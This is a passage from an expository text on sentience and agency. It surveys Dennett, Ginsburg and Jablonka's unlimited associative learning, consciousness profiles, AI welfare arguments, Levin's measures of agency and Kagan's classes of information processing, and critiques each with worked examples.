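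Immunity also comes closer than *Stentor* to meeting Dretske's condition that an organism should be able to learn new signs of the same danger. One virus has many shapes on its surface, different B cells come to bind different ones, and the receptors are varied enough to bind even shapes that our ancestors never encountered. An allergy then looks like a real error, since the body treats a harmless protein, such as one in peanuts, as a threat. One can still describe the same events as a chemical reaction that happens to be bad for the patient. But the case for calling an allergy an error is stronger than for a bacterium swimming towards a useless chemical, because the body acquired its response to peanuts and might have acquired a different one.

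What the immune system learns has few uses, however. A child who learns that red berries are poisonous can avoid them, warn a friend or use the fact in a story. Someone who had measles in infancy may have a good record of it in their B cells, but they can't consult it, so they have to ask their parents or take a blood test to find out if they had it.

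## Sensitivity and sentience: a gradual slope or a step

A bacterium responds to sugar and a B cell responds to a virus, but few people believe that either feels anything. *Sentience*, the capacity to feel, is much less common than *sensitivity*, the capacity to respond, which even camera film, litmus paper and a car's fuel gauge have. Dennett doubted that the difference between the two was as deep as it looks. The scientists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka think that something did change when animals began to feel, and that a certain kind of learning shows which animals can feel.

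### Dennett's missing ingredient

Dennett complained that nobody had properly defined sentience, although everyone agreed that it required sensitivity plus a further factor, which he called *x*. Anatomy and behaviour gave conflicting clues about which animals had *x*. An octopus is built more like an oyster than a trout, but British law came to forbid operating on one without anaesthetic because octopuses behave so intelligently. Rhesus monkeys are built much more like us, but the primatologist Marc Hauser had told Dennett of males that lost a testicle in a fight, licked the wound in silence and mated a day or two later. This is only an anecdote, and a monkey that shows no sign of pain may still feel it.

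Dennett didn't find *x* in the functions of pain either. Pain teaches an animal not to repeat what hurt it, but simple mechanisms can do this without any other sign of a mind. Pain also makes an animal spare an injured limb until it heals. Dennett's example was a toad with a broken leg. The toad can't hunt as usual, it can easily learn to avoid whatever causes this state, and it leaps only in an emergency. We are tempted to call this state pain. Nothing we know about toads suggests that this one dreads the next emergency or regrets the jump that broke its leg, though we are tempted to imagine that too.

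Dennett thought that people search from two directions for *x*, whatever sentience has beyond mere sensitivity. Working up from simple systems, they add one feature at a time, such as a damage detector or a way of learning from injury. Each time they remark that a mere robot could have that feature, so sentience must be something more. Working down from human experience, they take features away. Toads can't dread or regret, but it seems unfair to deny that they feel pain for that reason, so people conclude that dread and regret are inessential. What they subtract on the way down may be what they are looking for on the way up, in which case *x* will always seem to be missing. Dennett claimed only that this might be happening, but he thought that possibility was enough to shift the burden of proof to those who believe in *x*.

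Dennett's own hypothesis was that no such ingredient exists and that sentience comes in every possible grade. People still have to draw lines, because they need rules about how to treat animals, but he thought it very unlikely that they would discover a morally decisive step "in what is otherwise a ramp". He also found the idea of such a step morally unattractive. If scientists identified *x* and tested the toad for it, a toad with *x* would deserve the protection we owe to creatures in pain, while anyone could do anything to a toad without it. He could not imagine an undiscovered feature that would justify so large a difference. We already know that a toad is neither a person nor a simple machine, and he thought its many ways of protecting itself might be enough to earn it some regard.

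This is persuasive if *x* is an unknown component, like an undiscovered gland. But an opponent can say that *x* is familiar, because it is what people feel when they break a leg. We don't know whether toads feel it too, and the answer would affect how we should treat them. Dennett replied that once we know what a creature can notice, remember and concentrate on, no further question remains about whether "the mental lights" are on. Many philosophers reject that reply, and the toad example doesn't settle the matter. A smooth evolutionary history doesn't settle it either, since gradual causes can have abrupt effects, as when steadily heated water starts to boil.

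Dennett thought that suffering mattered morally, but he distinguished it from pain. Some abused children cope by *dissociating*, or treating the pain as if it belonged to someone else, and most psychiatrists agree that this reduces their suffering. Dennett inferred that suffering requires a lasting subject to whom the pain matters. He also imagined an offer to compress a year's pain into five minutes of agony with no after-effects. He would have accepted even if the total doubled, and he expected that anyone would. But if suffering were intensity multiplied by duration, people would be grateful for a service that doubled their suffering. He concluded that suffering can't be separated from a creature's plans, fears and memories, and that we should look for it in animals' lives, not in their brains.

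It would follow that most animals can feel pain but can't suffer as people do. Dennett admitted that this conclusion was suspiciously convenient for farmers and hunters. He made a partial exception for dogs, because long breeding for human company might have given them some of the necessary organisation. But the argument from the five minutes of agony is weaker for animals, because a person can accept the offer knowing that the agony will end, while an animal in a trap may not know this. The conclusion also fits awkwardly with the ramp. Dennett thought that the only clear threshold came with human language, and he didn't want to rest much moral weight on it. But if serious suffering needs something like the organisation that language and culture give people, that threshold carries a good deal of moral weight.

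### Unlimited associative learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka took the title of their 2019 book, *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*, from Aristotle's scheme. In *Consciousness*, Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025) describe three great transitions: to living things, to conscious living things, and to conscious living things that reason. These correspond to Aristotle's nutritive, sensitive and rational souls. Ginsburg and Jablonka use "sentience" and "consciousness" interchangeably for subjective experience of any kind.

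They borrowed their method from the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti, who wanted to study the origin of life although nobody agreed on what life was. Gánti listed capacities that most scientists would accept as jointly sufficient for life, such as metabolism, a boundary and reproduction. He then looked for a single trait that required all of them and chose *unlimited heredity*, the ability to pass on so many possible variations that no lineage could exhaust them. Finding this trait in a system is good evidence that the transition to life is complete, even without a definition of life.

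Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, apply the same method to experience. Their list has eight capacities:

- combining features into whole objects
- making information available throughout the system
- attending to some things and ignoring others
- representing the world and the body
- holding information together over time
- evaluating things as good or bad
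- acting with a body
- distinguishing oneself from everything else

They don't claim that any one of these is necessary for consciousness, only that all eight together are sufficient in a living organism.

The single trait supposed to require all eight is *unlimited associative learning*. Associative learning can link one event to another, as in Pavlov's dogs, or an action to its result, as *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (2016) explains. The unlimited kind allows more associations than any animal could form in its lifetime. It has five components, which honeybees can illustrate.

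First, the animal can learn about *compound stimuli*, patterns of several features. Suppose a bee finds sugar at a yellow card and at a violet card, but never at a card that combines the two colours. A bee that added up what it had learned about each colour would prefer the combined card. To avoid that card, the bee has to treat the combination as different from its parts. Bees can solve problems of this kind. Second, the animal can learn about *novel stimuli*, which trigger no reflex and which it has never associated with a reward.

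The third component is *second-order conditioning*, in which one learned signal teaches another. A bee extends its tongue when it expects sugar water. An experimenter first teaches it that one odour means sugar, then repeatedly presents a second odour followed by the first, without sugar. The bee begins to extend its tongue at the second odour, although that odour has never come with food. The fourth component is *trace conditioning*, in which the signal ends before the reward arrives. The sugar comes a few seconds after the odour stops, so the bee can learn the connection only if it retains some trace of the odour. The last component is the ability to quickly change the value the animal gives to something, for example when a good source of food becomes dangerous.

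Such learning plausibly needs the eight capacities. For example, an animal can't learn about a pattern without combining its features, or link events separated in time without retaining information about the earlier one. It must also distinguish its own movements from outside events, or it will draw false conclusions about the world from changes it caused.

Birch and colleagues report that unlimited associative learning is probably present in most vertebrates, in some arthropods, including bees and fruit flies, and in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. These groups are only distantly related, so consciousness may have begun three separate times. In vertebrates, it probably began more than 500 million years ago. Dennett's toad is a vertebrate, so on this theory its broken leg probably does hurt. *Stentor* and the immune system fall well short of unlimited associative learning, even if they can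 form simple associations.

The evidence behind this list is incomplete. Researchers had tested the components separately, and Birch and colleagues knew of no experiment that combined them. In bees, much of the evidence for compound stimuli comes from vision and the evidence for second-order conditioning from smell, so bees might be using two narrower mechanisms. It is also hard to be sure that an odour has completely gone before the sugar arrives. Ginsburg and Jablonka think sea slugs and roundworms lack this kind of learning, but few people have looked for it. In any case, failing the test would not show that an animal feels nothing, because the marker can be evidence only for sentience, not against it.

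### Does the marker track experience?

Some support comes from experiments on people, who can report what they experienced. In one procedure, a tone is followed a second later by a puff of air in the eye. There is evidence that people learn to connect the two only if they consciously notice them and their order. When the tone continues until the puff arrives, people may learn the connection without noticing it. Birch and colleagues predict that every component of unlimited associative learning will turn out to require awareness. If an experimenter hides an image from awareness by flashing another straight after it, people may still learn simple things about the hidden image, but unlimited associative learning about it should be impossible.

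*In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, Birch's review of the 2019 book, warns that people can learn a surprising amount about things they don't consciously perceive, and can even learn to fear pictures they are unaware of having seen. The marker would fail if someone showed the whole package of abilities with a stimulus they weren't conscious of. Even if it works in people, applying it to bees requires assuming that their very different brains don't do unconsciously what people can do only consciously.

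Some philosophers hold that a mental state is conscious only if the creature also represents itself as having that state, and they think the marker counts far too many creatures as conscious. Those who attribute experience to all living things think the marker appears far too late to show where experience begins, though they can accept it as sufficient for experience.

Ginsburg and Jablonka's transition is more gradual than it first appears, because they accept that there will be borderline cases, as there are between a molecule of sugar and a living bacterium. They also believe that experience consists of the listed processes working together, so they don't add a mysterious *x* either. They differ from Dennett mainly over whether the parts of a mind appear together. He thought that its features appeared in an "unsynchronized, inconsistent, and patchy fashion", in evolution and in individual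 development, whereas they predict that the components of unlimited associative learning form a natural cluster.

Researchers can test whether the cluster is real. If it is, a species with one component should be more likely to have the others, and the components should help one another to develop. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, impairs trace conditioning in people, rabbits and rats, so it should impair the other components too. But Birch and colleagues allow for exceptions, and they don't say how many would refute their claim. A pond snail has already shown second-order conditioning with tastes, although its group supposedly lacks the full set of components. Many similar cases would favour Dennett's view.

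Jablonka and Ginsburg's latest argument for a real transition is that it changed how evolution works. Animals that can perceive and evaluate whole patterns use them to choose mates and prey, which influences how other species evolve. For example, a poisonous butterfly benefits from a striking pattern only if birds can learn to avoid it. Jablonka and Ginsburg call this *mental selection* and place it between ordinary natural selection and deliberate breeding by people. The argument supports a step in learning better than a step in feeling, because the butterfly would benefit just as much if birds learned its pattern and felt nothing. Their answer to this objection depends on their theory that such learning brings consciousness.

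### Why a robot could pass and feel nothing

A computer program might one day learn in this open-ended way, and Birch and colleagues accept that it could do so without most of the eight capacities. They compare such a program to a virus to explain why this would not refute their view. A virus can vary endlessly, as living things can, but only because it uses the machinery of a living host. A computer virus likewise depends on a human programmer. Neither shows that unlimited heredity could have arisen in a world without life.

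In the same way, a program's learning would be *derived* from the people who designed it. Evolution could build unlimited associative learning only from the parts available in animals, and on this theory those parts are enough for experience. An engineer can produce the same ability without some of those parts. The ability is therefore good evidence of consciousness in an animal but not in a program.

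This protects the theory from an easy counterexample, but it also means we can learn little about machines from the marker. Having a designer doesn't show that a machine feels nothing. Checking a robot for the eight capacities directly wouldn't settle the question either, since Birch and colleagues claim that these are sufficient only in living organisms.

In *When Will Robots Be Sentient?*, Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) thought that the failure to build an AI that could learn in any domain was a major obstacle to conscious robots. They thought such learning requires the same organisation in a machine as in an animal. The machine would have to be highly sensitive to its surroundings and have some ultimate value, such as its own persistence, to give all its behaviour and learning a shared context. It might also have to be made of soft materials that react to many kinds of conditions,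 and its body and behaviour might have to develop together in stages.

The ultimate value would make some outcomes better than others for the machine, as the needs of a living body do for an animal. Bronfman and colleagues are more cautious about the materials, saying only that a machine may need soft ones. Their position is stricter than the 2020 paper's. If the ability to learn in any domain requires the animal kind of organisation, a program without it should fail to learn so broadly. But if a program can take a short cut, as the 2020 paper allows, we can infer little about its organisation from its broad learning. Bronfman and colleagues say that even a robot that met all their conditions would only bring us closer to a sentient machine.

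### A profile instead of a ladder

Both the ramp and the three transitions suggest that we can rank creatures as higher or lower. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, object to ranking species as more or less conscious. Doctors use such a scale, from coma to full wakefulness, but critics think it leaves out too much even for human patients. Animals probably differ in still more ways, and Birch and colleagues say it barely makes sense to ask whether a person is more conscious than an octopus.

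They propose five dimensions instead. *Perceptual richness* is the amount of detail an animal consciously perceives, and must be judged separately for each sense. Elephants probably experience smells in more detail than people do, and sights in less detail. *Evaluative richness* is how finely an animal's experiences vary from good to bad. Rats will enter a colder chamber for a sweeter drink, which suggests they weigh discomfort against pleasure.

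*Unity* is how far an animal has a single point of view. Birds lack the thick band of fibres that joins the two halves of a mammal's brain, and most pigeons can't use one eye to recognise certain things they have learned with the other. An octopus's arms are partly independent of its brain, so it might have nine points of view, though nobody knows. *Temporality* covers both the smooth flow of experience and the ability to recall the past or imagine the future. Scrub jays, for example, plan ahead when they store food.

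*Selfhood* ranges from distinguishing one's own body from the world to being aware of oneself as someone who has experiences. In one experiment, small fish called cleaner wrasse saw in a mirror a coloured mark on their throats and often scraped their throats as if to remove a parasite. Researchers disagree about whether this shows that the fish are aware of their own bodies.

The five scores together would make up a species' consciousness profile. A species that scored higher than another on every dimension would rank above it overall. But if one species scored 3 for unity and 1 for temporality, and another scored 1 and 3, we could rank them only by deciding how much weight to give each dimension, and nothing in biology determines those weights.

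No such scores exist yet. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) applies the scheme to the crow family and finds that these birds stand out for temporality, even compared with people, but it says precise values are hard to assign. A single dimension can also cover separate abilities. Visual richness, for instance, includes both how much an animal sees at once and how small a difference it can detect, and a species might do well on one and badly on the other. Birch and colleagues admit that the choice of five dimensions is partly practical.

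The profile doesn't replace Ginsburg and Jablonka's marker, because it describes what a creature's experience is like if it has any. The paper on corvids explicitly doesn't argue that the birds are conscious. The profile is a more direct objection to Dennett's picture of a ramp. But Dennett called the continuum "multistranded", and his remarks about patchy features fit a profile better than a slope.

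### Could agency matter without feeling?

Dennett held that only things with minds can care what happens to them, and that this is why it matters morally which things have minds. In *Robots with Moral Status?* (2022), David DeGrazia also ties moral status to having interests, and he separates consciousness from sentience. In the narrower sense common in ethics, a sentient being has experiences that feel good or bad. A robot that saw colours but never liked or disliked anything would be conscious but not sentient, and it is hard to see how anyone could hurt it.

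*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) considers whether agency could give an AI system moral standing even if it had no experience. It distinguishes three levels of agency. An *intentional* agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions, as a dog does when it fetches its lead because it wants a walk. This is stricter than Dennett's intentional stance, which we can take towards a thermostat, because the agent must actually have these states and they must work together. A *reflective* agent can also accept or reject its own desires, like a smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes. A *rational* agent can also ask whether its beliefs and desires are justified.

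One argument for giving agency moral weight starts from the idea that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. A man whose wife secretly despises him may never find out or feel any worse, but many people would say his life is going badly because he wanted to be loved. If frustrated desires can harm someone who never feels the frustration, perhaps they can harm an agent that never feels anything. A different argument, in the Kantian tradition, bases respect on the ability to govern oneself by reasons. This second argument applies most naturally to rational agents, whereas the argument from desires could apply to intentional ones.

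The case of the deceived husband proves less than it seems to. Although he doesn't feel this particular harm, a critic can say that his desire matters only because he is a conscious person who cares about being loved. The Kantian argument avoids this difficulty but faces another, because a machine might follow reasons well without caring whether anyone interfered. Setting the bar at rational agency would not exclude babies or dogs from moral concern, because Long and colleagues treat agency and consciousness as separate routes to it, either of which could be enough.

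Each route requires a moral claim and a factual one. For agency, the moral claim is that it suffices for moral standing, and the factual claim is that some AI systems will have it in the near future, which Long and colleagues take to mean by roughly 2035. If, for illustration, the first claim has a probability of 30 per cent and the second 20 per cent, and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 6 per cent. Long and colleagues argue that a realistic possibility of moral standing is enough to oblige AI companies to begin assessing their systems and preparing policies.

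They think caution favours animals, because wrongly denying an animal moral standing is often much worse than wrongly granting it. With AI systems, both errors could do grave harm, so they don't simply recommend erring on the side of generosity. If people protected a vast number of programs that had no interests, they might sacrifice the needs of people and animals for nothing. If the programs did have interests and people ignored them, the victims could eventually outnumber the animals that people now use.

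## Attempts to measure degrees of agency

If an agent could matter morally without feeling anything, it would be useful to know how much agency a system has. Levin has proposed two ways of ranking systems, by how far their goals reach and by what it takes to change their behaviour. He and Chis-Ciure have also proposed a formula for how efficiently a system searches for solutions. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs, an Australian company that builds computers containing living neurons, has worked with colleagues on an approach that sorts systems by how they process information. All these researchers want their scales to cover cells, animals and machines.

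### How far a system's goals reach

In physics, the light cone of an event contains everything that could affect it, or that it could affect, by a signal no faster than light. Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, borrowed the term for minds. An agent's *cognitive light cone* covers the events in space and time that it can measure and try to control. Levin draws it with time on the vertical axis and all three dimensions of space on one horizontal axis. The present is in the middle, with memory below and anticipation above.

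A tick has a small cone, because it senses and affects only what is next to it and remembers very little. A dog remembers a good deal, but nobody can get it to care about what will happen in two weeks or several miles away. People can remember things for up to a century and plan decades ahead, and they sometimes try to influence the whole planet. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) compares what different creatures can do about sugar. A bacterium tracks the sugar around it, while a person can buy sugar for a cake or work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century.

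In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) stressed that the cognitive light cone represents the size of a system's goals, not the range of its senses. A radio telescope picks up signals from other galaxies but doesn't act to change anything there. Levin uses "goal" as an engineer would, to mean a state that the system works to reach and returns to after a disturbance.

A cone can also shrink, and Levin argues that this happens in cancer. Most cells in a body help to maintain organs, a task that is much larger than any one cell and lasts for decades. In his account, cancer cells lose electrical contact with their neighbours and go back to maintaining only themselves. They may kill the body, and so themselves, within a year. In experiments on tadpoles, his group made normal pigment cells behave like spreading cancer by changing the voltage of certain other cells. The opposite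 change in voltage could stop cancer genes from producing tumours. These results are good evidence that electrical signals help to keep cells cooperating, but they don't show how far the cells' goals reached before or after.

To measure a cone, a researcher would have to disturb things at different distances and see which disturbances the system works to undo. The cone's reach in time is harder to test than its reach in space. A thermostat may keep a room warm for thirty years, but it corrects only the present temperature, so its goal doesn't reach thirty years ahead. The researcher would need evidence that the system is acting now for the sake of a later state, as when a squirrel buries nuts, though the squirrel might be following an instinct without anticipating winter. Levin's figures for ticks, dogs and people are rough estimates. He called his scheme "semi-quantitative" and conceded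 that it needed much more work before anyone could readily apply it to animals or machines.

Chis-Ciure and Levin calculated how far ahead two organisms look, and got about a third of a second for an amoeba and six hours for a flatworm. They call such numbers educated guesses. The first figure is the time a chemical takes to spread across the amoeba, and the second is the length of one phase in the life of the worm's stem cells. Both are durations of processes in the body, and a slow process, such as bread baking, need not involve any looking ahead.

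Even with good measurements, it would be hard to say which of two cognitive light cones was larger. A swallow that returns each spring to last year's nest travels thousands of kilometres. A villager who plants an orchard for her grandchildren may never leave the valley, but her plan extends decades into the future. To compare the two, we would need a way to convert kilometres into years. Physics uses the speed of light to convert between distance and time. Levin suggested that the speed at which information crosses an agent's body might serve a similar purpose, but he left the idea for later work.

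### What it takes to change a system's behaviour

Levin's other ranking, the *axis of persuadability*, orders systems by the most efficient way to change their behaviour. With a mechanical clock, one has to alter the parts. With a thermostat, one can change the set point without knowing how the heating works. One can train a dog with rewards without knowing how its brain stores the lesson, and with a person a good argument may be enough. The further along the axis a system lies, the less one has to know about how it works inside, because the system makes more of the necessary internal changes itself.

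Levin's example is teaching a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. In principle, one could connect equipment to the bird's neurons, work out which patterns correspond to dancing, and stimulate other neurons to make the bird press the right button. Nobody can do that today, but people can train the pigeon. Levin suggests trying to train networks of genes too, which biologists usually control by altering the genes. Since simulated networks can learn, doctors might one day train real ones with well-timed doses of drugs.

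Researchers find a system's place on the axis by testing different methods on it and comparing the control each one gives with the effort and knowledge it takes. Treating a thermostat as if it had hopes and dreams gives no extra control over it, so the thermostat belongs near the bottom. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* adds that overestimating a system's agency is no worse than underestimating it, because both make our dealings with the system less effective. That may be true in a laboratory, but the harms from the two errors are less evenly balanced in ethics, as the debate about the welfare of animals and AI systems shows.

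Nobody has said how to add up effort and knowledge, so the axis has no units. A system's position on it also depends on the experimenter's tools. If engineers invented an easy-to-use device for rewiring pigeons' brains, rewiring would become the most efficient method, and the pigeon would move down the axis without having changed. Levin accepts that his rankings depend on the observer. To describe the pigeon itself, one could instead ask which methods work at all, however much effort they take, since the pigeon could still learn from rewards after the invention. But then the axis becomes a short list of abilities, such as having a set point, learning from rewards and responding to reasons, which is closer to the floors of Dennett's Tower than to a continuous scale.

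Being easy to steer is also different from being an agent. A gullible person gives way to arguments that a stubborn one ignores, but we wouldn't say the gullible person has more agency.

### Counting the savings over blind search

Chis-Ciure and Levin's search efficiency gives an actual number. They started from the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, who in 1972 described human problem-solving as a search through possible states. A chess player, for example, searches through positions by considering moves. Chis-Ciure and Levin define a *problem space* by five things:

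- the states a system can be in
- the moves between them, each with a cost
- the constraints that rule out some moves
- a way of scoring states as better or worse
- a horizon, meaning how many steps ahead the system takes into account

Search efficiency, *K*, compares the system with one that moves at random in the same space:

*K* = log₁₀(τ₀ / τ₁)

Here τ₀ is the average cost of reaching the goal by random moves, and τ₁ is the system's average cost. If *K* is 0, the system does no better than chance, and if *K* is negative, it does worse. If *K* is 1, the system reaches the goal at a tenth of the cost of random moves, and if *K* is 2, at a hundredth.

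Suppose a mouse walks straight from the closed end of a corridor to some cheese at the other end, 10 steps away. A mouse that stepped forwards or backwards at random would take 100 steps on average, because the average for this kind of random walk is the square of the distance. *K* is therefore log₁₀(100/10), which is 1. In a corridor 100 steps long, the direct walk takes 100 steps and the random walk takes 10,000 on average, so *K* is 2. The mouse does the same thing in both corridors but scores twice as much in the longer one. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that *K* automatically allows for the difficulty of the task, since the random searcher faces the same task. In this example, though, the score depends entirely on the length of the corridor.

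The result also depends on what we count as blind search. Suppose a mouse knows nothing about the cheese but never turns round until it reaches a wall. It gets to the cheese in 10 steps, so compared with this mouse, the one that walks straight to the cheese has a *K* of 0. Chis-Ciure and Levin always use a random walk as the baseline, but few creatures move so randomly. Even *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs when there is no food to follow.

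They also say one can add up *K* across the stages of a complex search. This works only when the efficiency gains multiply, as they can when a blind searcher has to get everything right at once, like someone guessing the combination of a lock. When one stage follows another, the steps add up instead. Two ten-step corridors in a row would take the random mouse 200 steps and the direct one 20, so *K* would still be 1, not 2.

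A more basic limitation is that the researcher has to decide in advance what the goal is. A marble dropped into a bowl settles at the bottom much sooner than it would by moving at random, so it would have a high *K* if we counted the bottom as its goal. We therefore can't use the formula to show that an amoeba has goals and a marble doesn't.

### An amoeba and a headless flatworm

Chis-Ciure and Levin calculated *K* for *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba that crawls towards the source of the chemical cyclic AMP. They imagined a cell 100 micrometres, or about ten cell lengths, from its goal. They used measurements of how fast randomly wandering cells spread out to estimate that a blind search would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the actual journey at about 100 seconds, so the amoeba is 150 to 200 times faster than a blind search, and *K* is between 2.18 and 2.30. Another common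 formula for random movement halves the estimated blind-search time, which lowers *K* by 0.3.

The figure of 100 seconds may be too low. Chis-Ciure and Levin also say that the amoeba pushes out a temporary foot about 3 micrometres long roughly every 15 seconds. If each push moves the cell forward by the full length of the foot, the journey takes about 500 seconds and *K* falls to between 1.5 and 1.6, which is still much better than chance. Comparing the amoeba with chance makes sense here, because amoebas do wander when they have no chemical to follow, and researchers can time both kinds of movement. But as with the mouse, starting ten times further away would raise the amoeba's score by 1, as long as it could still detect the chemical.

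Their other case is much more surprising. Barium blocks channels that cells use to control their voltage. Maya Emmons-Bell and colleagues in Levin's laboratory found in 2019 that about 83 per cent of planarian flatworms kept in a barium solution lost their heads within three days. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had normal-looking heads that could tolerate barium. After a month in fresh water they lost this tolerance, and a second dose destroyed their heads within a day, so the change was not permanent and genetic. The worms had altered the activity of about 2,700 genes, roughly 2 per cent of the total. Levin argues that planarians never meet barium in the wild and so should have no inherited response to it.

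To estimate how long a blind search would take, Chis-Ciure and Levin assumed that the worm had to change ten of the 2,700 genes together. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one choice every 30 hours, they would need about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds to try them all, far longer than the age of the universe. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so *K* is about 21.

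Chis-Ciure and Levin regard ten genes as a cautious assumption, but nobody has shown that ten is the right number. The same calculation with other numbers gives very different results.

| Genes that must change together | Possible choices | Time to try them all | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 million | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21 |
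| 20 | 1.6 × 10⁵⁰ | 5.6 × 10⁴² years | 44 |

The worm scores barely above chance with two genes and twice the published score with twenty, although its behaviour is the same in every row.

The calculation also assumes that the stem cells have to try every choice. If one choice in a billion protected the worm, a blind search would need about a billion tries, which would take the stem cells about 34 years. *K* would then be about 2.5, close to the amoeba's score. On the other hand, the 37 days include the time it took to grow a head, so the cells may have found the solution much earlier, which would raise *K*.

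It is also unclear how much of the search the worm did. Levin himself suggested that the worm's cells may treat the stress caused by barium as something familiar, such as the overexcitation in epilepsy, and reuse an old response. In that case, much of the search happened long ago through natural selection, but the worm's *K* includes all of it.

Chis-Ciure and Levin admit that *K* is only as good as its baseline. They think its advantage is that researchers have to state their assumptions, which is a fair point. The measure is also reliable for comparing systems on the same task. If one strain of amoeba makes a journey in 100 seconds and another takes 200, their scores differ by 0.3 whatever the baseline, because the blind search's time cancels out. But we could simply compare the two times instead. We need the baseline only to compare different tasks, such as crawling towards a chemical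 and growing a new head, and the baseline depends most on guesswork in those comparisons.

### Three classes of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that outward behaviour is a poor guide to agency. The best poker player may lose because of bad cards, and two systems can behave alike but work differently inside. They therefore look at how a system turns its input, *I*, into its output, *R*, and divide systems into three classes.

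In Class I, the system only scales its input:

*R*(*t*) = *α*(*t*) *I*(*t*) + *ε*(*t*)

The gain, *α*, may vary over time, but independently of the input, and *ε* is random noise. A loudspeaker is like this if someone else controls the volume. Anyone who knows the volume setting can recover the input from the output, apart from the noise.

A Class II system applies a fixed rule, *T*:

*R*(*t*) = *T*(*I*(*t*)) + *ε*(*t*)

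The rule can transform the input irreversibly. It can also use an internal state that depends on earlier inputs, which gives the system a memory that the equation doesn't show.

In Class III, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done:

*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ(*I*ₜ) + *ε*ₜ

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

In the second line, a further rule, *G*, determines the next step's rule from the present rule and the present output. Kagan and colleagues put biological neural networks and some artificial ones in this class.

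They claim that belonging to Class III, which means having a rule that changes in this way, is necessary for agency but not sufficient. The distinction matters because one of their Class III examples is a modified electronic component, which few people would call an agent. In one passage they go further and call this kind of adaptivity "a minimal expression of agency", which doesn't follow from its being necessary. They hold that moral status requires conscious agency, which their classes don't measure.

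The classes don't measure planning or goals either. A chess program with fixed code can look many moves ahead, but it seems to belong in Class II, below an electronic component that doesn't plan at all. The classes could still describe a necessary condition, but they aren't a general scale of how capable an agent is.

### The simulations and the tests

Kagan and colleagues simulated one system from each class. Their Class I thermostat multiplies its input by one of two gains, and an outside clock switches between the gains at regular intervals. The switching does not depend on temperature, so the simulation is more like a heating timer than a thermostat.

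For Class II they used an ideal *memristor*, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. An internal variable, *η*, increases as current flows and gradually fades when the current stops. The higher *η* is, the lower the resistance. When the voltage reverses, the current keeps changing for a while because *η* takes time to adjust.

The Class III system is the same memristor, except that it multiplies the incoming signal by an amplitude, *A*, and adds an offset, *b*. Both change slowly according to running averages of the memristor's own activity. The offset rises when the average of *η* is below a target and falls when it is above, much as the tags on a bacterium's receptors build up or disappear. Oddly, the amplitude equation as printed raises *A* when the activity is already more variable than its target, which could make the deviation worse.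 Class III requires only that the rule changes, whether or not the change benefits the system.

They then tested the simulations in three ways. In one test, they fed in a smoothly rising and falling wave and plotted the output against the input. The thermostat has no memory, so a given input always produced the same output at a given gain, and the plot showed two straight lines, one for each gain. The memristor's output also depended on whether the voltage had been rising or falling, so its plot formed a *hysteresis loop*. The adaptive memristor also traced a loop, but one that shifted and changed shape over time.

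Another test, *rolling regression*, fits a straight line to four seconds of data at a time, moving forward one second after each fit. The slope measures how strongly the system is responding. During this test, the frequency of the input wave rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second. The slope levelled off for the ordinary memristor but rose markedly for the adaptive one after about 30 seconds.

Finally, they measured the *lag*, or how long the output took to change sign after the input did. The thermostat had no lag, the memristor had a small constant one, and the adaptive memristor's lag kept growing.

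The results fit the three classes, but rolling regression can mislead. Kagan and colleagues place simple electronic filters, which let slow waves through and block fast ones, in Class II. If such a filter starts to block waves at about one cycle a second, its regression slope will fall from 0.99 to 0.01 as the input speeds up, even though the filter has not changed. A researcher could avoid mistaking this fall for a change in the filter by running the same input twice, because a fixed filter will produce the same curve both times.

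*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) cites a theorem by Edward Moore, which shows that no finite series of external tests can determine what function a sealed box computes. For example, a box might copy its input a thousand times and then start reversing it. Looking inside often helps, but the paper also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can work out from the code what every possible program will do.

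### A changing rule or a changing state?

The class of a system can be unclear even to someone who knows exactly how it works. Kagan and colleagues list classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but engineers commonly use both names for a thermostat that turns the heating either fully on or fully off. Kagan and colleagues may be distinguishing the two by memory. If a thermostat turns the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C, then at 20°C the heating stays in whichever state it was already in. That takes one bit of memory, which would put the device in Class II. A thermostat with a single threshold has no such memory, but it doesn't fit Class I either, because you can't tell from "heating on" whether the room is at 12°C or 18°C.

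The line between Class II and Class III is harder to draw. Suppose a device multiplies its input by *T*, then adjusts *T* according to its output:

*R* = *T* × *I*

next *T* = *T* + 0.1(1 − *R*)

Suppose the input stays at 2 and *T* starts at 0.3. The first output is 0.6. This is 0.4 short of 1, so *T* rises by 0.04 to 0.34, and the next output is 0.68. Then *T* rises to 0.372 and the output to 0.744. The device appears to belong in Class III, because its output keeps changing the number it multiplies by.

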